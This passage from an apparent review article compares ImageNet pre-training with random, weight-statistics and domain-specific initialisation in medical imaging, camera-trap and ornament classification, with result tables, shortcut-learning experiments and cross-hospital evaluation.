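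AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. On the full retinal dataset, ImageNet pre-training raised ResNet-50's AUC from 96.4% to 96.7%. The smallest network, with 1.1 million weights to ResNet-50's 23.6 million, scored 95.8% with or without pre-training. On chest X-rays, pre-training helped with some diseases and hurt with others, but most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

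Pre-training helped ResNet-50 more when there were fewer retinal images. The table gives the model's AUC in per cent, and the third column is a control called "Mean Var".

| Training images | Random weights | Weight statistics only | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not tested | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

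For the control, Raghu and colleagues drew random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's ImageNet weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but removes the learned filters. With 10,000 images, the control achieved about three-quarters of the gain from pre-training. It also made training faster. Part of the benefit of ImageNet weights on these images therefore did not come from learned visual features.

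With 5,000 images, two of the small networks reached 93.6% from random weights and gained at most 0.3 points from pre-training. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly compensates for using a network that is too large for the dataset. But the pre-trained ResNet-50 still scored highest, so it would have been the best choice with 5,000 images.

### Copying only the lowest layers

Raghu and colleagues also copied ImageNet weights into only the lower part of ResNet-50, gave the rest random weights, and trained everything on the retinal images. They counted the steps each version needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first convolutional layer saved more steps than adding any later block. Filling that layer with Gabor filters computed from a formula worked as well as copying it. In another version, they copied the layers up to the second block and halved the width of the randomly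 initialised layers above. This network matched full transfer in speed and accuracy.

The lowest layers mattered less for final accuracy on small datasets. With 5,000 images, copying only the first pre-trained layer raised the AUC from 92.2% to 92.9%, less than a third of the gain from copying all layers. Most of the gain must have come from higher layers, through either their features or the scale of their weights.

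The team's similarity measurements also give reason for caution when inferring a layer's usefulness from how much it changes during fine-tuning. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed little during training even when they started from random weights. A layer that barely changes during fine-tuning may therefore be contributing useful features, or the network may be large enough to work around it. Conversely, *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) found that pre-training on natural images clearly beat training from scratch on medical images, even though fine-tuning changed the features substantially.

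### Smaller datasets and vision transformers

Matsoukas and colleagues repeated the weight-statistics control on a wider range of data in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*. They used five medical datasets and four architectures, and ran each combination five times. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Scores for the retinal images measure agreement with experts' grades, scores for the skin images are recall, and the rest are AUC. A perfect score is 1 on every measure.

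| Dataset | Images | ResNet-50: random | ResNet-50: statistics | ResNet-50: ImageNet | DeiT-S: random | DeiT-S: statistics | DeiT-S: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
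| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

On the three smaller datasets, ImageNet weights helped both networks, and the weight statistics alone gave at most a fraction of the gain. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu and colleagues studied an unusual case, in which convolutional networks train on very large datasets unlike ImageNet. They say weight statistics explain most of the small gains in that case. This fits the ResNet-50 results on the tissue images, but on the chest X-rays the statistics gave no gain.

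The two groups also got different results on small retinal datasets. Weight statistics accounted for most of ResNet-50's gain in the first study and almost none in the second. The second group used fewer images, shrank them to less than half the width, and graded five levels of disease instead of separating urgent cases from the rest. Any of these differences could have contributed to the discrepancy.

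The transformer DeiT-S depended on ImageNet features even when trained on hundreds of thousands of medical images. To find which layers mattered, Matsoukas and colleagues copied ImageNet weights up to a chosen depth and initialised the later layers using only the statistics of the ImageNet weights. Most of the benefit came from the early blocks, and copying the first five worked about as well as copying all 12. These blocks need to learn to combine information from neighbouring patches, which a convolutional filter does by design. Without the copied weights, DeiT-S failed to learn this from the medical images. In the convolutional networks, copying each layer's weights helped a little on small datasets, but no layer helped much on large ones.

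These tests again used held-out images from the training datasets, so they measure accuracy without distribution shift. The same control gives a similar result for image generation. Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, trained networks to generate radiology images, using 530,534 CT and MRI slices in the main comparison. For models that work directly on pixels, pre-training to generate ImageNet images reduced the distance between generated and real scans by 21–34%. Neither weight statistics nor medical pre-training achieved the same gain. A network that generates scans has to model every part of the image, so this result may not apply to diagnosis.

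### Discarding the upper layers

In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2023) removed the top layers of a pre-trained network, attached a new head and fine-tuned what remained. They reasoned that many diseases appear as abnormal textures or blobs, which lower and middle layers can detect.

They compared this with full fine-tuning, fine-tuning only the upper layers, and Raghu and colleagues' version with narrower upper layers. The table gives the AUC for the three classification tasks.

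| Task | Images | Full fine-tuning | Upper layers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 4,724 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| Dividing cells | 20,552 | 0.925 | 0.928 |
| Blood clots on lung CT | 1,797 | 0.821 | 0.854 |

The shortened ResNet-50 for COVID-19 had 6.3 million weights instead of 23.5 million. However, the gains on the first two tasks are no larger than the variation between three runs, and the CT network was pre-trained on the video dataset Kinetics-600 rather than ImageNet. Peng and colleagues also tried several cut-off points and reported the best, but tried only one version of full fine-tuning. It is safer to conclude that removing the top layers did no harm and reduced the computation needed to run the network.

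All the methods compared start from pre-trained weights, so the comparison can't separate the value of the lower ImageNet layers from the value of a smaller network. The small networks that Raghu and colleagues trained from scratch suggest that size alone could account for part of the result. Peng and colleagues tested ordinary accuracy and did not test separately at new hospitals.

### Chest X-rays, CT and retinal scans as starting points

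*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, May 2026) compared several sources of pre-training images for radiology, including radiology images and everyday photographs. The tests included hospitals that had supplied no training data. Each additional pre-training stage used 100,000 images and a method that needs no labels. Krones then fine-tuned a small ViT on 75,312 chest X-rays from Bethesda in the United States, five times per starting point. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over five diseases. Only the Bethesda column measures performance on images from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

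| Pre-training | Bethesda | Hanoi | San Juan, Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.7 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.5 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 72.5 |
| ImageNet, then chest X-rays | 82.0 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet, then retinal scans | 80.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet, then chest CT | 79.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 71.9 |
| chest X-rays only | 81.8 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 74.1 |
| chest CT only | 79.5 | 76.3 | 86.8 | 71.8 |

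Pre-training on chest X-rays from a separate collection, MIMIC-IV-CXR, improved on the ImageNet result by 1.5 points in Bethesda and 10.7 in Hanoi, so testing only at the home hospital in Bethesda would have missed most of the benefit.

Pre-training on chest CT after ImageNet gave lower scores than ImageNet alone. The difference was 0.8 points in Bethesda, where results varied little between runs. In Hanoi it was 3.7 points, but the ImageNet runs there varied by about as much, and in San Juan the two were practically equal. Krones suggests that training on CT erases what the network learned from ImageNet. The last row of the table supports this, because a network trained on CT without ImageNet did almost as well as one trained on both.

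Pre-training on retinal scans worked slightly better than pre-training on chest CT at all four sites, although CT shows the same organs as a chest X-ray. The CT images may have been less varied, because Krones counted every slice of a scan as a separate image and neighbouring slices look much alike. The training method also mattered. A ViT pre-trained only on labelled chest X-rays from the same collection reached 76.7% in Bethesda and 65.5% in Hanoi, well below ImageNet pre-training.

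Pre-training on a different kind of X-ray can work less well than pre-training on ImageNet. Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, classified 5,300 dental X-rays from 3,243 patients, keeping each patient's images together when they divided the data. With the same architecture, ImageNet weights gave a macro F1 of 0.979 and chest X-ray weights gave 0.937. They fine-tuned only the last block and the head, so the lower layers could not adapt. Full fine-tuning might have reduced the difference.

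Rahman and Bagci then trained the ImageNet version on one of two Bangladeshi clinics and tested it on the other. The score fell by an average of only 0.008. Both clinics used the same sensor, so the test involved new patients but not a new device. They did not repeat the test with the chest X-ray weights.

*On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) reports that public medical datasets, or combinations of them, can outperform ImageNet as a source for pre-training, so ImageNet may not be the best source for medical images in general.

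### Shortcuts in scans

Networks that start from different pre-trained weights can be equally accurate on familiar scans and still rely on different evidence. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet weights with weights from RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They added a shortcut, such as a small text tag or a slight smoothing of the image, to some training scans that showed disease. At test time, they put it on the healthy scans instead. A network that relies on the shortcut rates healthy patients as more likely to have the disease than sick ones, and its AUC drops below 0.5.

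ImageNet and RadImageNet weights did about equally well on ordinary tests. The CT experiments used 500 images for training and validation and 1,710 for testing. With the tag, the AUC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet weights and to 0.22 for RadImageNet weights. With smoothing, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet weights and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet weights. A shortcut based on patients' recorded gender, tested on 400 chest X-rays, gave a smaller average difference of 0.12.

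Juodelyte and colleagues warn that ImageNet weights make medical networks prone to shortcuts. On CT scans, however, networks trained from random weights relied on the shortcuts about as much, which suggests that ImageNet weights failed to reduce this weakness rather than causing it. RadImageNet weights did reduce it on CT scans, but they did not protect against noise added to X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays.

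These tests placed the tag or smoothing on healthy scans, a combination absent from training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would call this an out-of-support shift, so it fits their rule that the choice of starting weights can matter in such shifts.

Early layers may explain some of the difference between ImageNet and RadImageNet pre-training. In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a ResNet-50's loss responds to coarse and fine patterns in the image. Networks with ImageNet weights responded more to fine patterns, and those with RadImageNet weights more to coarse ones. This difference largely persisted after fine-tuning on 375 CT images or 375 knee scans. The added noise and smoothing mostly affected fine patterns, which the ImageNet networks quickly learned to use.

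To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues removed fine detail from the ImageNet images before pre-training. The resulting network was about as resistant to the shortcuts as one trained on RadImageNet, or more so. Strengthening the fine detail in RadImageNet made the network trained on it vulnerable to them. These are the most direct interventions in this group of studies, although the filtered ImageNet also had its 1,000 classes merged into three. The study measured the whole network, so the role of the early layers is inferred from other work showing that those layers change little. Filtering could also be harmful if a diagnosis depends on fine detail.

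Pre-training can instead make a network rely less on a shortcut if the network has already learned the intended distinction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to separate cats from dogs in photographs where fur colour correlated with the label. The network trained from scratch relied mainly on colour, while the one with ImageNet weights relied more on the kind of animal. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs but no lung tumours, so it does not give a medical network a comparable advantage.

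### Camera traps in Kenya and Tanzania

Pre-training on the most similar-looking images did not work best for camera-trap photographs either. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (August 2026), Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 17 kinds of animal in photographs from Kenya. They used 700 training images per class, 11,900 in total, and tested on about 10,260 images labelled by an expert. They compared four sets of starting weights: random weights, ImageNet weights, weights from Snapshot Serengeti (a camera-trap project in Tanzania), and ImageNet weights trained further on Serengeti images. They trained each version three times, stopping when it reached 97% accuracy on its training images.

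ImageNet weights gave higher accuracy than Serengeti weights, which were usually only slightly better than random ones. Using both sources was no more accurate than using ImageNet alone, but training reached the stopping point in fewer passes.

The Serengeti stage used 11,200 images, 700 for each of 16 species, while ImageNet has more than a million. Ramanujan and colleagues had found on iWildCam that the amount of pre-training data mattered more than its subjects, so the Kenyan result doesn't show that photographs of dogs and furniture are better preparation than the same number of African wildlife. Training and test images also came from the same Kenyan project, so the result is ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning, and the network might do worse in a new reserve.

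### Historical ornaments and living cells

*Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data* (Haridis and Zhou, August 2026) used pictures from an 1857 book of ornaments. The dataset has 1,901 images from 19 cultures, with only 12 in the smallest class. In each pass, the network received one random crop of each image in the single-crop version and seven in the multi-crop version. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged so that each culture counts equally.

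| Network and crops | From scratch | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, single crop | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-18, seven crops | 75.3 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50, single crop | 58.0 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-50, seven crops | 77.9 | 84.1 |

Networks trained from scratch with seven crops came within two points of pre-trained networks with one crop. Haridis and Zhou conclude that repeated sampling of local detail can largely replace general pre-training for such structured designs. But when both used seven crops, ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights still scored 6.2 points higher than ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

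Longer training may explain much of the recovery. Every network trained for 40 passes, so the multi-crop version processed about 479,000 crops and the single-crop version about 68,000. The single-crop version also drew a new random crop in each pass, so 280 passes would have given it nearly the same training. He, Girshick and Dollár had already shown that networks starting from random weights need much longer training. Haridis and Zhou used ten-fold cross-validation and repeated each experiment ten times, but all the images came from one book. The results therefore measure in-distribution accuracy and don't cover ornaments drawn by another artist.

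Specialised pre-training can also follow general pre-training. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models*, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and colleagues (2026) continued training a DINOv2 model on 130,000 unlabelled microscope images, then fine-tuned it on labelled cells from 15 datasets. The model also performed well on three datasets not used in training, though these held only 40 images in total. Because DINOv2 did not start from ordinary ImageNet weights, this is stronger evidence about the value of a second pre-training stage than about ImageNet.

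### Differences between hospitals

A network can become unreliable at another hospital even if it keeps most of its AUC. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on 153,255 chest X-rays from one source and tested on 25,596 and 29,318 images from two other institutions. At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, the AUC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and DINOv3 weights ranked highest at both institutions. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports much larger losses on scores that depend on a decision threshold. The networks in that study typically still detected most disease but produced many more false positives.

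The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network flags every patient who scores above 0.5, and a new scanner raises all scores by 0.2. The order stays the same, and so does the AUC, but healthy patients who would have scored 0.4 now score 0.6 and are wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would correct this without retraining any layer.

Besides using different scanners, a new hospital may have older or sicker patients, more cases of some diseases, and doctors who label images differently. Krones's ImageNet network scored higher in San Juan than in Bethesda, perhaps because the Spanish images were clearer or the diseases in them were easier to recognise. A difference in score between two hospitals therefore can't be attributed to the images' appearance alone, and the early layers may not be responsible for it.

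Comparisons between pre-training sources are hard to interpret because ImageNet and medical collections differ in the number, variety, resolution and labelling of their images, and researchers often use different training methods on them. Full fine-tuning also makes it unclear which layers produced the benefit. Experiments that tune the first or last layers for each pair of scanners give clearer evidence, but they usually still compare different patients. Scanning the same patients on two machines would keep anatomy, disease and diagnosis fixed, so researchers could retrain one block at a time and attribute the result to the change in image appearance.
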